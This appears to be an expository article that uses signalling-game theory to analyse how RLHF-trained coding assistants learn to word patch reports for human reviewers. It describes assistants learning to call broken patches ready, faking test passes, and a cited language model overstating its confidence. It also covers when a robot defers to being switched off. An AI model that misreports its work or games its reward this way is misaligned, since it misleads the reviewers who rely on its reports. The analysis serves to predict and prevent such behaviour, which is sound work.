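# How learning AI agents adapt to the way people interpret their signals

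## Signals, readers and learning agents

In a signalling game, one party knows something that another does not and sends a message, which the other party then acts on. Philosophers, economists and biologists have used such games for about half a century to study language, job markets and animal calls. The same structure fits an AI agent whose output people read before they decide something. For example, a coding assistant might write a patch, a small change meant to repair a fault in a program, along with a short report on what was wrong, what it changed and whether the tests pass. A human reviewer reads the report, perhaps skims the code, and either merges the patch into the program or sends it back. If developers train the assistant on what reviewers decide, it will tend to produce reports that get patches merged. Those reports may well be accurate, but that depends a good deal on how reviewers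 read them, which a signalling game can help work out beforehand.

In these games, the assistant is the sender and the reviewer is the receiver. The state is the fact that the sender has access to and the receiver lacks, which here is whether the patch works. To "know" the state, the sender only needs to be able to vary its output with it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023), which concerns AI companies rather than AI models, treats a signal as any observable output that others can use to form beliefs, including what a sender leaves out. Applied to the assistant, this definition means that its message includes the report's wording, length and confident tone, as well as a missing caveat.

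Before reading, the reviewer has some expectation of how often the assistant's patches work. This is the prior belief. The report turns it into an updated belief, and Bayes' rule fixes how large the correct change is: take the cases in which the patch works and this report appears, and divide by all the cases in which this report appears. If, say, 60% of patches work, and the assistant writes "ready to merge" about all of those and about half of the broken ones, then

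P(works | "ready to merge") = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

If the assistant had written the same words about every patch, the calculation would give 0.6, the reviewer's starting estimate. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) define informational content in roughly this way. A signal carries information about a state when the state's probability given the signal differs from its probability without it. So how much evidence a phrase provides depends on how often the sender uses it in each state, which can't be worked out from its dictionary meaning. A reviewer seldom knows those frequencies and has to estimate them.

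### Equilibrium: what senders and receivers can settle into

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the simplest signalling game in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a version in which nature picks a state, the sender observes it and chooses a signal, and the receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act. Both players earn 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong, so their interests coincide. With two equally likely states, a receiver who guesses earns 0.5 on average. If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act, both earn 1. Swapping the two signals would work just as well, which is why Lewis could call their meaning conventional.

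Such an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) calls this a "steady state". The equilibrium is separating when each state gets its own message, as here, and pooling when the sender gives the same message in every state. With three or more states, an equilibrium can also mix the two, for example by using one message for two states and another for the third.

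Lewis's game also has equilibria in which the messages convey no information. If the messages bear no relation to the state, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. Game theorists call this babbling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that babbling is possible in every game of cheap talk, meaning a game in which messages cost the same whether true or false, because a message can then affect the payoffs only through what the receiver does with it. Equilibrium analysis therefore identifies where a pair of learners could settle, but not where they will. Even learners with a common interest may not reach an informative equilibrium. Skyrms describes populations that settle into pooling when one state is much likelier than the other, since the receiver does tolerably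 well by always acting as if the likely state holds. A reviewer whose assistant is nearly always right is in a similar position. Merging everything works well enough, but a reviewer who does so gives the assistant no incentive to make its reports informative.

Unlike Lewis's players, job applicants and employers want different things. The economist Michael Spence built the standard model of this case in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the paper's worked example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Applicants can buy education, which in this example does not make them more productive. An amount *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants stay away if 2 − *y\**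 is below 1, and more productive ones enrol if 2 − *y\**/2 is above 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups. At a threshold of 1.5, enrolling would leave less productive applicants with 0.5 and more productive ones with 1.25, compared with 1 for not enrolling. Education here is a costly signal, meaning one that is more expensive to send when it is false. For the coding assistant, the closest equivalent might be a test that the reviewer can rerun, which is easy to supply for a patch that works and harder for one that does not.

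Without the difference in cost, the signal can no longer separate applicants, though they may still send it. If half the applicants are of each kind, and the employer pays 1.5, the average value, to those who reach a threshold below 0.5 and 1 to everyone else, then everybody enrols and the employer learns nothing. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information. A counterpart in code review might be a "testing performed" section that every report contains because reviewers send back reports without one.

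A loop holds this pattern in place. The employer sets wages according to its beliefs, the wages determine which applicants buy education, and the people hired supply the evidence on which the employer revises those beliefs. In equilibrium, the evidence never contradicts the beliefs that produced it. A coding assistant is in recognisably the same loop, with merged patches in place of wages and a model in training in place of applicants. Spence also separates signals, which the sender can alter, from indices, such as age, which it cannot. Training can alter nearly everything in a written report, so a coding assistant offers its readers few indices. A test log from a machine the assistant does not control is closer to an index.

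### How an agent learns what to send

Lewis assumed that players choose rationally and know that the others do too. Shea and colleagues describe how Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning and kept the rest of the model. This substitution is possible because in choice, learning and evolution alike, the consequences of a behaviour change the rule that produced it. Researchers can therefore apply signalling games to a trained model without first deciding whether the model reasons.

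In machine learning, the sender's rule is its policy, which gives the probability of each output in each situation. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning is systematic trial and error that changes the policy so that outputs followed by high reward become more probable. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the process using urns. The sender has one urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for messages. It draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that message. If the receiver then picks the right act, the message gains weight, as if another ball for it had been added to the urn. If an urn starts with one ball for each of two messages, each message has a probability of 1/2. After one success, the successful message's probability rises to 2/3. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of urns,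 but reinforcement learning adjusts them in the same direction, making rewarded outputs more probable.

The reward is easy to write down for a game with right and wrong acts, but nobody has a formula for a good code report or a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore replaces hand-written reward functions with learned models of what people prefer, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which it traces to Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The procedure starts with a model that has already learned to produce text, and it has three steps.

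Ratings come first. People see two outputs, *y*₁ and *y*₂, for the same prompt *x* and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a network *r* that gives each output a score, so that the scores predict the choices:

P(rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. In the last step, optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers a family of "direct-alignment" methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons, though the policy still learns from people's choices.

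The formula relates a prompt and an output to a person's preference, with no term for the state. Whether the patch really works can influence the reward only so far as it influenced the raters, who may have run the code or may have read the report and liked it. RLHF therefore puts a receiver inside the training process. The receiver may be someone paid to judge outputs, who supplies annotator feedback, or a user, who supplies user feedback by approving an output or merging a patch. The person whose reactions shaped the policy need not be the person who later relies on it.

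### Three senses of "anticipating" the reader

People say that a well-trained assistant anticipates how a reviewer will interpret its report. This can mean at least three things, which lead to different predictions.

Adapting to readers can mean that training has selected outputs which readers reward. The urn model is the simplest case. After enough rounds, the sender's messages closely fit the receiver's habits, though the urns contain only counts of past successes. The sender doesn't represent the receiver or look ahead. Spence made a similar point about people, writing that an applicant who buys education because it pays "need not think of himself as signaling". An agent like this is fitted to the readers it had in training, so if more careful readers replace them, its reports won't change until someone trains it again.

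An agent can also adapt by using an explicit model of the reader to predict the response to each message it might send, then sending the one with the best predicted result. Garrido-Merchán describes agents that hold a probability distribution over the policies their partners might be following and choose the best action given that distribution. In a more elaborate design, the partner models include the partner's own model of the agent, and so on in layers. An exact solution would need infinitely many layers, so programmers have to limit the number. Changing the reader model changes the agent's messages immediately, without retraining. If the model is wrong, the agent chooses messages that suit the modeled reader rather than the real one.

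The remaining sense applies to language models. A language model produces each word based on the whole conversation so far, which often contains many clues about who is reading. If one reviewer mentions a release that evening and another asks which edge cases the tests cover, the same model, with the same parameters, may give the first a brisk assurance and the second a list of caveats. The nearest parallel in Garrido-Merchán is a class of networks, trained on many related tasks, that learn to keep an implicit estimate of the current task in their internal memory. This is only an analogy, and a shift in tone does not by itself show that the model contains a distinct representation of the reader. Still, the output can change from one reader to the next while the policy stays fixed, which a count of past successes that ignores the conversation could not produce.

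A single system can anticipate its readers in more than one of these senses. RLHF may well reward a language model for picking up clues about its raters, in which case selection will have produced a model that makes inferences about them. To predict when a system's messages will change, it helps to ask whether that would take a change in its training, its model of the reader or the conversation.

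### Misleading without lying

A lie, as ordinarily understood, requires a speaker who believes a statement is false and intends the hearer to accept it. Selection can produce misleading reports without that belief or intention. Suppose the urn-model assistant has one urn for working patches and one for broken ones, and can send two messages, "ready to merge" and "needs more work". Suppose also that the reviewer merges whenever the assistant sends "ready to merge", and that every merge counts as a success. Balls for "ready to merge" then accumulate in both urns by the same rule, and neither urn ever gains a ball for "needs more work". The assistant ends up recommending broken patches, although the process involves no belief about the reviewer and no aim to deceive. When game theorists describe what such a sender "wants", they mean what training rewards.

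Rosenstock warns against the opposite habit, inferring a signal's content from the sender's intention. Anyone who does this will assume every misleading signal is hostile, but a signal can differ from what the sender intended for many reasons, and the sender may have had no intention at all.

Shea and colleagues define deception without reference to minds. It occurs when a message with false content leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. They take a message to be about the state in which sending it and acting on it leaves both sides better off than they would be without signals, because that shared benefit keeps the practice going. Their example is a courtship display that burdens low-quality males twice as much as high-quality ones. At one equilibrium, every high-quality male displays, a third of the low-quality males do too, and females accept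 half of the males who display. Both sexes gain only when the displaying male is of high quality, so the display means that he is. A low-quality male's display is therefore false, and he deceives the female if she accepts him. An assistant that usually reports accurately but occasionally calls a broken patch ready would fit the same pattern.

Shea and colleagues treat withholding information differently. In another of their cases, the sender uses one message for two states because a receiver who could tell them apart would act in ways that suit the sender less. The receiver chooses an act that suits both states fairly well and earns 8 instead of the 10 it would have earned with full information. Skyrms counts this as deception because the message raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one. Shea and colleagues disagree because the receiver acts on something true, if vague.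 Their view seems more useful for software reports. "The crash no longer occurs" may be true whether the patch repaired the fault or merely hid it, and a reviewer can still ask which it did.

The definition also affects what a critic has to prove. To show that an assistant's reports mislead, a critic needs a record of which patches worked, what the assistant reported and what reviewers did next. To show that the assistant lied, the critic would also need evidence of what it represents as true and what its output was meant to achieve, which is much harder to get.

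## Writing down the game for a given system

To predict whether an assistant's reports will come to inform or mislead its reviewers, we have to model the system as a game, and small differences in how the system works can reverse the prediction. Suppose 25% of a coding assistant's patches are sound, the reviewer merges a patch when she is at least 60% confident that it is sound, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each merge and 0 otherwise. We also need to know what the assistant can observe, what it loses by making a false report, how the reviewer interprets reports, and who adapts to whom.

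### Who knows what

The assistant can signal whether a patch is sound only if it has information about that. If it runs the tests before writing its report, the report can depend on the results. If it never runs them, it may write the same report for sound and unsound patches because nothing in its input distinguishes them. Its wrong reports are then simply errors, and the reviewer could not make them more accurate by reading more carefully.

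*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay a fee to delegate it to an AI agent that may fail. The agent observes its own chance of success, which is either high or low, and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't see the actual chance, and she doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it reports honestly. When it fails, it may have been unlucky, lacked ability or overstated its confidence.

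The model should also include what the receiver learns after deciding. In this game, the user sees how well the agent does only if she delegates. Code reviewers are in much the same position, because a faulty patch usually leaves a record of failure only if they merge it. So when an agent's report leads them to reject a patch that would probably have failed, the report also keeps that failure off the agent's record.

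The human can also have private information. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI either acts or asks, a human either trusts it or oversees it, and each has a parameter that the other cannot observe. When the AI acts without asking, it never finds out whether the human was willing to oversee, so it learns nothing about her parameter. A reviewer also knows things the assistant does not, such as how much a fault would harm the project. It is reasonable to leave these out of the game unless they affect which report gets a patch merged.

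### What earns the reward

The reward in the model should be the event that training records, which may differ from what the developers hoped to encourage. Arghal and colleagues make the gap explicit. Their agent collects its fee *c* whenever the user delegates, whatever happens next. The user gets *r* if the task succeeds and spends effort *e* if she does it herself. She gains by delegating when the chance of success is above

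1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

With *r* = 10, *e* = 5 and *c* = 1, this comes to 0.6, which is one way to get the reviewer's 60%. Merging a sound patch leaves her 4 better off than writing the fix herself, and merging an unsound one leaves her 6 worse off. The assistant earns 1 in both cases, which creates the conflict of interest. If developers also deducted more than 1 for every merged patch that turned out unsound, the assistant would lose by getting one merged, and most of the conflict would disappear.

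Deployed systems often learn from something close to a merge. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains the model that suggests edits on users' responses to its suggestions. It reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The model may have learned to hold back bad suggestions, or it may have learned which suggestions people accept without much thought. The acceptance rate alone can't show which happened, so someone would have to check the accepted code.

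### Whether a false message costs more

A signal can separate sound from unsound patches only if it is harder to produce for the unsound ones, as education was for Spence's less productive applicants. For a learning agent, that difficulty must also lower the reward. Running a large test suite takes computing time, but it lowers the agent's reward only if training penalises that time or the suite sometimes fails.

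Intuitions about people can mislead when the sender is an AI system. A detailed explanation from a human colleague is some evidence of care because it took an afternoon to write, but a language model can produce one about a broken patch in seconds. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that defective copies of high-quality output dilute any costly signal an AI system sends. The user then has to tell them apart, and how much work that takes depends on what she knows about the subject and about AI. So the game may need to include the effort of checking a signal as well as the effort of faking one.

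### How the receiver reads

A face-value receiver treats "ready to merge" as if the assistant wrote it only about sound patches. A receiver who understands the assistant's incentives works out when it would write that and discounts the message accordingly. In a third case, called persuasion with commitment, the sender fixes its rule for choosing messages in advance and the receiver knows the rule. Designers do something similar when they fix how an interface displays a model's uncertainty. In *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) study users who then decide, over repeated use, whether to accept an output or verify it.

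A calculation by Arghal and colleagues suggests that scepticism is a poor substitute for an informative report, even when the receiver understands the reporting rule. They put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They then calculated how this reporting would affect two idealised users, modelled mathematically rather than observed in an experiment with people. The user who took reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew the reporting rule and responded as well as possible could avoid only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to avoid the rest.

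Real reviewers probably use a mixture of strategies, and the mixture can change. Hila's delegation-verification model lists five. At one end, the user treats the output as a prompt for her own reasoning and accepts a conclusion only after reconstructing it. At the other, she accepts by default. In between, she may develop the work jointly with the AI, audit every output before using it, or decide case by case whether to check, based on how serious an error would be. Users switch strategies depending on how competent the system seems, which errors they notice and how tiring it is to check.

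Hila extends this to a population using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. Here checking is the cooperative choice, since everyone benefits from reliable work but only the checker spends the effort. Once most people delegate, careful users fall behind on output and may give up checking, which Hila calls delegation lock-in. The model is schematic, with no supporting data and no estimates of how fast any of this happens. Still, it is a reason not to treat the share of face-value readers as constant, since an assistant that is right most of the time may well increase it.

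### Who adapts faster

The relative speed of the two sides determines whether the problem is a game at all, as far as prediction is concerned.

In standard RLHF, the reader is frozen, because developers hold the reward model fixed while they optimise the policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner among other agents faces a single-agent decision problem exactly when the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. Equilibrium in a signalling game also requires the receiver's beliefs to follow by Bayes' rule from what the sender actually does (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*). A frozen reader may not meet this requirement, because its way of reading came from an earlier policy's outputs and doesn't change when the new policy starts to use the same phrases about different patches. The question is therefore which output this reader scores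 highest in each state. This holds even if the original raters were sceptical, because their scepticism fitted the outputs they saw.

A reader who adjusts faster than the agent creates a different problem. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, use the example of spam, where the filter is the reader and the spammers are the agents. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the best email is the one that does well after the filter has reacted to it. They prove that, when the speeds differ enough and both sides use suitable learning rules, the slower side ends up as the leader, meaning the side whose choice the other responds to.

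By this logic, an assistant that developers retrain once a year is the leader, and reviewers who learn its habits within weeks are the followers. But training has to measure the reward after the reviewers have adjusted. If the developers train on reactions from the first days after a release, they optimise the assistant for a way of reading it that reviewers will soon abandon.

Both sides can also adapt together. Cursor has described training its coding agent on live user interactions and producing a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, every five hours. Most users barely change how they read code suggestions in that time. Over several months they do change, and by then hundreds of checkpoints have adapted to them. Equilibrium analysis can show where such a process could settle, but the process may not settle. Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which one player controls *x*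 and has payoff *xy*, while the other controls *y* and has payoff −*xy*. Each repeatedly adjusts their own number in the direction that improves their payoff. The equilibrium is at zero, but after fifty steps the players' distance from it has grown from 0.71 to 0.91.

One can place a given system by comparing the time between policy updates with the time it takes reviewers' merge decisions to shift noticeably after the reports change. The placement also depends on whose reactions the updates use. An assistant that learns only from a fixed reward model is optimising against a fixed interpretation of its signals, however quickly its actual users learn.

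### The patch example

The first case is cheap talk with a reviewer who understands the incentives. If one wording gets more merges than the others, training favours it for every patch, because a merge gives a reward of 1 whether or not the patch is sound. The reviewer's confidence on reading that wording then falls to 25%, and she stops merging. Using several wordings doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after each wording, weighted by how often the assistant uses it, must average 25%, so the wordings can't all reach the 60% she needs to merge. Any wording that falls short gets no reward, and training would replace it with one that does better. In equilibrium, the reviewer merges nothing and writes every fix herself, even though a quarter of the patches are sound and would have spared her that work.

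This outcome is extreme because the assistant's reward doesn't depend on the state. When the two sides' interests partly overlap, cheap talk can still carry coarse information. The assistant could also get some patches merged if it were bound to a reporting rule that the reviewer knew.

If the reviewer takes its reports at face value, the assistant learns to call every patch ready, as the urn-model assistant did. The reviewer then merges every patch, and 25% of them are sound. Even if only 30% of reviewers take the reports at face value and the others understand the incentives, the assistant still learns to call every patch ready because that works best for it, and 30% of patches are merged.

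Now suppose the assistant can attach a passing run of a full test suite, which subtracts 0.2 from its payoff for a sound patch and 1.3 for an unsound one. The larger deduction might reflect the work of making a broken patch pass. If the reviewer merges only patches with a passing run, a sound patch earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and an unsound one would earn 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. The assistant therefore attaches the run only to sound patches, so the reviewer can rely on it. Separation requires the reward for a merge to lie between the two deductions, so raising the reward to 1.5 would break it even if the tests stayed the same.

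If faking a pass costs only 0.5, an unsound patch would earn 0.5 from a reviewer who trusts the suite, so the two kinds no longer separate. The suite can still carry some information. In one equilibrium the assistant fakes a pass for two-ninths of the unsound patches, which brings the reviewer's confidence in a passing patch to exactly the level at which she is indifferent:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 2/9) = 0.6.

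She merges half of the patches that pass. Faking a pass then earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, so the assistant gains nothing by faking more or less often, while a real pass still earns 0.3. In another equilibrium, she distrusts the suite, the assistant doesn't run it, and she merges nothing.

The last column below uses the values of 10, 5 and 1 from earlier and compares the reviewer's result with writing every fix herself.

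| Signal and reviewer | Patches merged | Sound share of merged patches | Reviewer's average gain per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, understands the incentives | 0% | none merged | 0 |
| Cheap talk, face value | 100% | 25% | −3.5 |
| Test suite, faking costs 1.3 | 25% | 100% | +1 |
| Test suite, faking costs 0.5 (the partly informative equilibrium) | about 21% | 60% | 0 |

### When the human is the sender

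In some of the best-known signalling models in AI safety, the human is the sender. Her private information is what she wants, and the machine has to interpret her actions.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model a person and a robot cooking together. Both earn the reward if they make the right dish, but only the person knows which dish that is. In one example, she wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot interprets her actions as if she thought it already knew the goal, and it fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot assumes she chooses her actions partly to inform it, and reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

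With four recipes and a simulated person who made occasional mistakes, the pragmatic approach produced the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal one. When the person acted much more randomly, the figures fell to 29% and 24%, so the advantage depends on her actions being fairly deliberate. Fisac and colleagues note that more than one convention can work, as in Lewis's game.

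Benavoli and colleagues analyse the off-switch problem, which asks when a robot would let a person turn it off. The person sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses them to estimate her preferences. It can then carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she allows the plan or switches the robot off. Deferring is always optimal if she chooses without error and the robot is uncertain about her preferences, and never optimal if she makes random errors and the robot is certain. In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices, robots that kept only a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same structure and calls it a modified signalling game, because the sender (the person) may move again after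 the receiver (the robot) has acted.

Benavoli and colleagues find that the person in the off-switch game has no incentive to deceive the robot, except possibly when random error distorts her choice in a single round. This is because they assume the robot's only aim is to serve her preferences. The finding doesn't carry over to a coding assistant that earns a reward per merge, because there the machine is the sender and the interests differ. Many real exchanges contain both games in turn. A developer is the sender when she describes the fix she wants, and the assistant later reports what it did. It may learn to oversell the result in that report even if it interpreted her request very well.

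### Modelling mistakes and how they show

Writing the intended goal into the reward is probably the easiest mistake to make. A model in which the assistant earns 1 for each sound patch predicts honest reports because that reward leaves out the conflict of interest. A sign of this mistake is that merges rise during training while the share of merged patches that later prove sound stays flat or falls.

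Getting the timing wrong leads to wrong predictions. Someone who applies equilibrium analysis to a frozen reward model may predict that confident wording will stop working, and then find that its score keeps climbing. Someone who treats live reviewers as frozen will expect a jump in acceptance after a release to last, and then see it fade over the following weeks as people catch on.

A supposed costly signal may take effort to produce without distinguishing good patches from bad ones. To check, one can take patches whose quality is known and compare how often the signal accompanies the good ones and the bad ones. If a passing test run is about as common in both groups, it does not help tell them apart.

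Errors that come from an agent's ignorance can also be mistaken for effects of its incentives. Arghal and colleagues separate the two by asking a model for its confidence on multiple-choice mathematics questions, first directly and then inside the delegation game. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% of the answers right, so it was overconfident even without an incentive. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy roughly doubled, from 10 to 19 percentage points. Only the increase is evidence of an incentive effect. An error that stays the same when the reward changes should be represented in the game as a limit on what the agent knows.

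Finally, an agent may respond to the right incentives without reaching the equilibrium. In the version of the game where the model knew its chances, an agent in equilibrium would, under some conditions, claim high confidence on every task it was likely to fail. The language model did so on 72% of those tasks. Its payoff estimates implied that the user would delegate after a high report about two-thirds of the time, but she always would. The model was following a prompt and had not trained on the game's rewards, so further training might well have closed the gap. When behaviour moves in the predicted direction but stops short, it is worth checking how the agent expects the reader to respond.

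## What the agent learns when the reader understands it

In the patch example, the assistant earned the same reward for every merge, so a reviewer who understood its incentives had no reason to believe its reports. Many rewards also depend partly on quality, for instance when a user who merges a faulty patch gives it a bad rating a week later. The assistant's interests then partly overlap with the reviewer's. Economists worked out in 1982 how much a sender in that position can convey to a rational reader. Researchers have only recently studied whether a learning agent conveys the same amount, and two simulation studies have produced different results.

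### How much a partly aligned sender can convey

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its best-known version, the state *x* can take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely. For the coding assistant, let *x* be how sound a patch is, and let *y* be how far the reviewer relies on it, from 0 (she rewrites it herself) to 1 (she merges it unread). The assistant observes *x* and writes a cheap-talk report. The reviewer then chooses *y*. The payoffs are

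assistant: −(*y* − *x* − *b*)²

reviewer: −(*y* − *x*)².

The reviewer does best by relying on the patch exactly as far as it deserves, while the assistant's reward peaks when she relies on it by *b* more than that. The number *b* is the size of the conflict of interest. (Economists call it the sender's bias.)

With *b* = 0.1, an exact, honest code can't last. If the reviewer believed every number she read, the assistant would do better by reporting a patch of 0.5 as 0.6. Once she learned to read 0.6 as 0.5, it would have to report 0.7 to get the same effect. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

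Suppose there are two intervals, "low" and "high", with a cut at *c*. Because losses are squared, the reviewer's best response to a report is the average of *x* given that report. This is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". For a patch exactly at the cut, both reports must earn the assistant the same, or patches just to one side would switch. The assistant's ideal response at the cut is *c* + *b*, so that value has to lie halfway between the reviewer's two responses:

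*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the reviewer chooses 0.15 or 0.65. For a patch at the cut, the assistant would like the reviewer to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Bad news is therefore fairly precise in this equilibrium (the patch is somewhere below 0.3), while good news is vague (it is somewhere above). If the assistant could send more precise good news, it would also send it about patches that fall just short.

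An interval of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the reviewer's expected loss, so her total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling she would always choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, so having two words reduces her loss by a little over 60%. As long as she responds correctly to the assistant's reports, its expected loss is always *b*² more than hers, or 0.041 here and 0.093 under babbling. Full honesty would reduce it to 0.01, so the assistant would also do better on average if it could commit to being completely honest. It can't do that in this game, and for almost any single patch a small exaggeration would lower its loss.

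A third interval doesn't fit. Applying the halfway condition at every cut makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the same derivation with the disagreement written into the receiver's payoff instead, so there the intervals shrink as the state rises. With *b* = 0.1, the second interval would have to be 0.4 longer than the first and the third 0.8 longer. Three intervals would need more than 1.2 of a range that is only 1 long. In general, *N* intervals fit only if

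2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

The formula allows up to three intervals at *b* = 0.05 and only babbling once *b* reaches 0.25. Babbling also remains an equilibrium at every smaller *b*, so the formula gives the most an equilibrium can convey. Garrido-Merchán calls this maximum "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed" and infers that a richer channel between agents with conflicting rewards won't carry more. This inference is right for agents in equilibrium, but a learning agent does not have to be in equilibrium.

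### Replacing the rational sender with a learner

Both simulation studies use Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The sender keeps a table with one entry, *Q*(*x*, *m*), for every pair of a state and a message. The entry is its running estimate of the reward for sending message *m* in state *x*. After each round, the sender moves the entry it has just used part of the way towards the reward *u* that it received:

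*Q*(*x*, *m*) ← *Q*(*x*, *m*) + *η* [*u* − *Q*(*x*, *m*)].

The learning rate *η* is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the reward that each update closes. If the estimate was −0.04, the reward is −0.01 and *η* is 0.1, the new estimate is −0.037.

The softmax rule turns these estimates into a policy:

P(*m* given *x*) = exp(*Q*(*x*, *m*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*x*, *m′*)/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all the messages *m′*. The temperature *τ* controls how much the sender experiments. With two messages whose estimates are −0.01 and −0.04, the better one has a probability of 57% at a temperature of 0.1 and 95% at 0.01. Training usually starts hot and cools down, so the sender tries many messages at first and later keeps mostly to those that have paid.

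The table has no entry for the reader, so the sender adapts to her only through selection. The sender also treats each state separately, without accounting for how exaggerating in one state changes the reader's response to the same message in another.

### Shared interests and imperfect codes

In 2009, before anyone ran these simulations, Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that players who follow the urn rule in Lewis's game always end up with a perfect code if there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* traces the urn rule to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's matching law.

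That guarantee disappears with more states. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but that the players can get stuck at an imperfect code. Suppose there are three states and three signals. The sender uses two signals interchangeably for the first state and one signal for the other two. The receiver always gets the first state right but has to guess between the others, so two-thirds of rounds succeed. The sender could fix this by reserving one of the first state's two signals for another state. But when the sender tries that, the receiver still interprets the signal as the first state, so the round fails and neither player is rewarded. Hu and colleagues' theorem shows that learning ends in a code of this form with positive probability.

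A coding assistant could similarly end up with several ways of saying that everything is fine and only one phrase, such as "minor issues remain", for two quite different problems. The reports are vague even though nobody's interests conflict, because neither the assistant nor the reader can make them clearer by changing alone.

### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) had two Q-learners play Sobel and Crawford's game, one as sender and one as receiver. There were six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, six messages, and eleven possible actions for the receiver. The receiver's table held an estimate for each message-action pair. Both learners had a learning rate of 0.1 and a temperature that started at 0.1 and decayed towards zero. They tried 101 values of *b* between 0 and 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations at each. They stopped a run when neither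 policy had changed by more than 0.1% over 10,000 rounds in a row, which typically took less than a million rounds.

Every run met that criterion, and most ended in a Nash equilibrium. The standard convergence proofs for Q-learning don't guarantee this, because they don't cover two learners that adapt to each other. The runs that didn't reach an equilibrium clustered around the values of *b* where full honesty stops being an equilibrium and where babbling becomes the only one. Even there, a player lost no more than about 0.00085 on average by not responding optimally.

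Condorelli and Furlan measured the share of the uncertainty about the state that a message removes, which is 1 for a perfect code and 0 for babbling. This share fell steadily as *b* rose. With six states, full honesty is an equilibrium as long as *b* is below 0.1, because the smallest possible exaggeration, 0.2, overshoots the sender's target by more than honesty undershoots it. However, the learners used a perfect code only when *b* was close to zero. By about 0.05, they had already dropped to the coarser equilibrium that is the best available just above 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

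The overall pattern held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states, the loss function, the learning rate and the speed of cooling. Slower cooling, which means more experimentation, brought the outcomes closer to the best equilibrium. With only three messages, the learners tended towards the most informative equilibrium possible. The classical theory therefore predicts these learners' behaviour quite well if the size of the conflict is roughly known.

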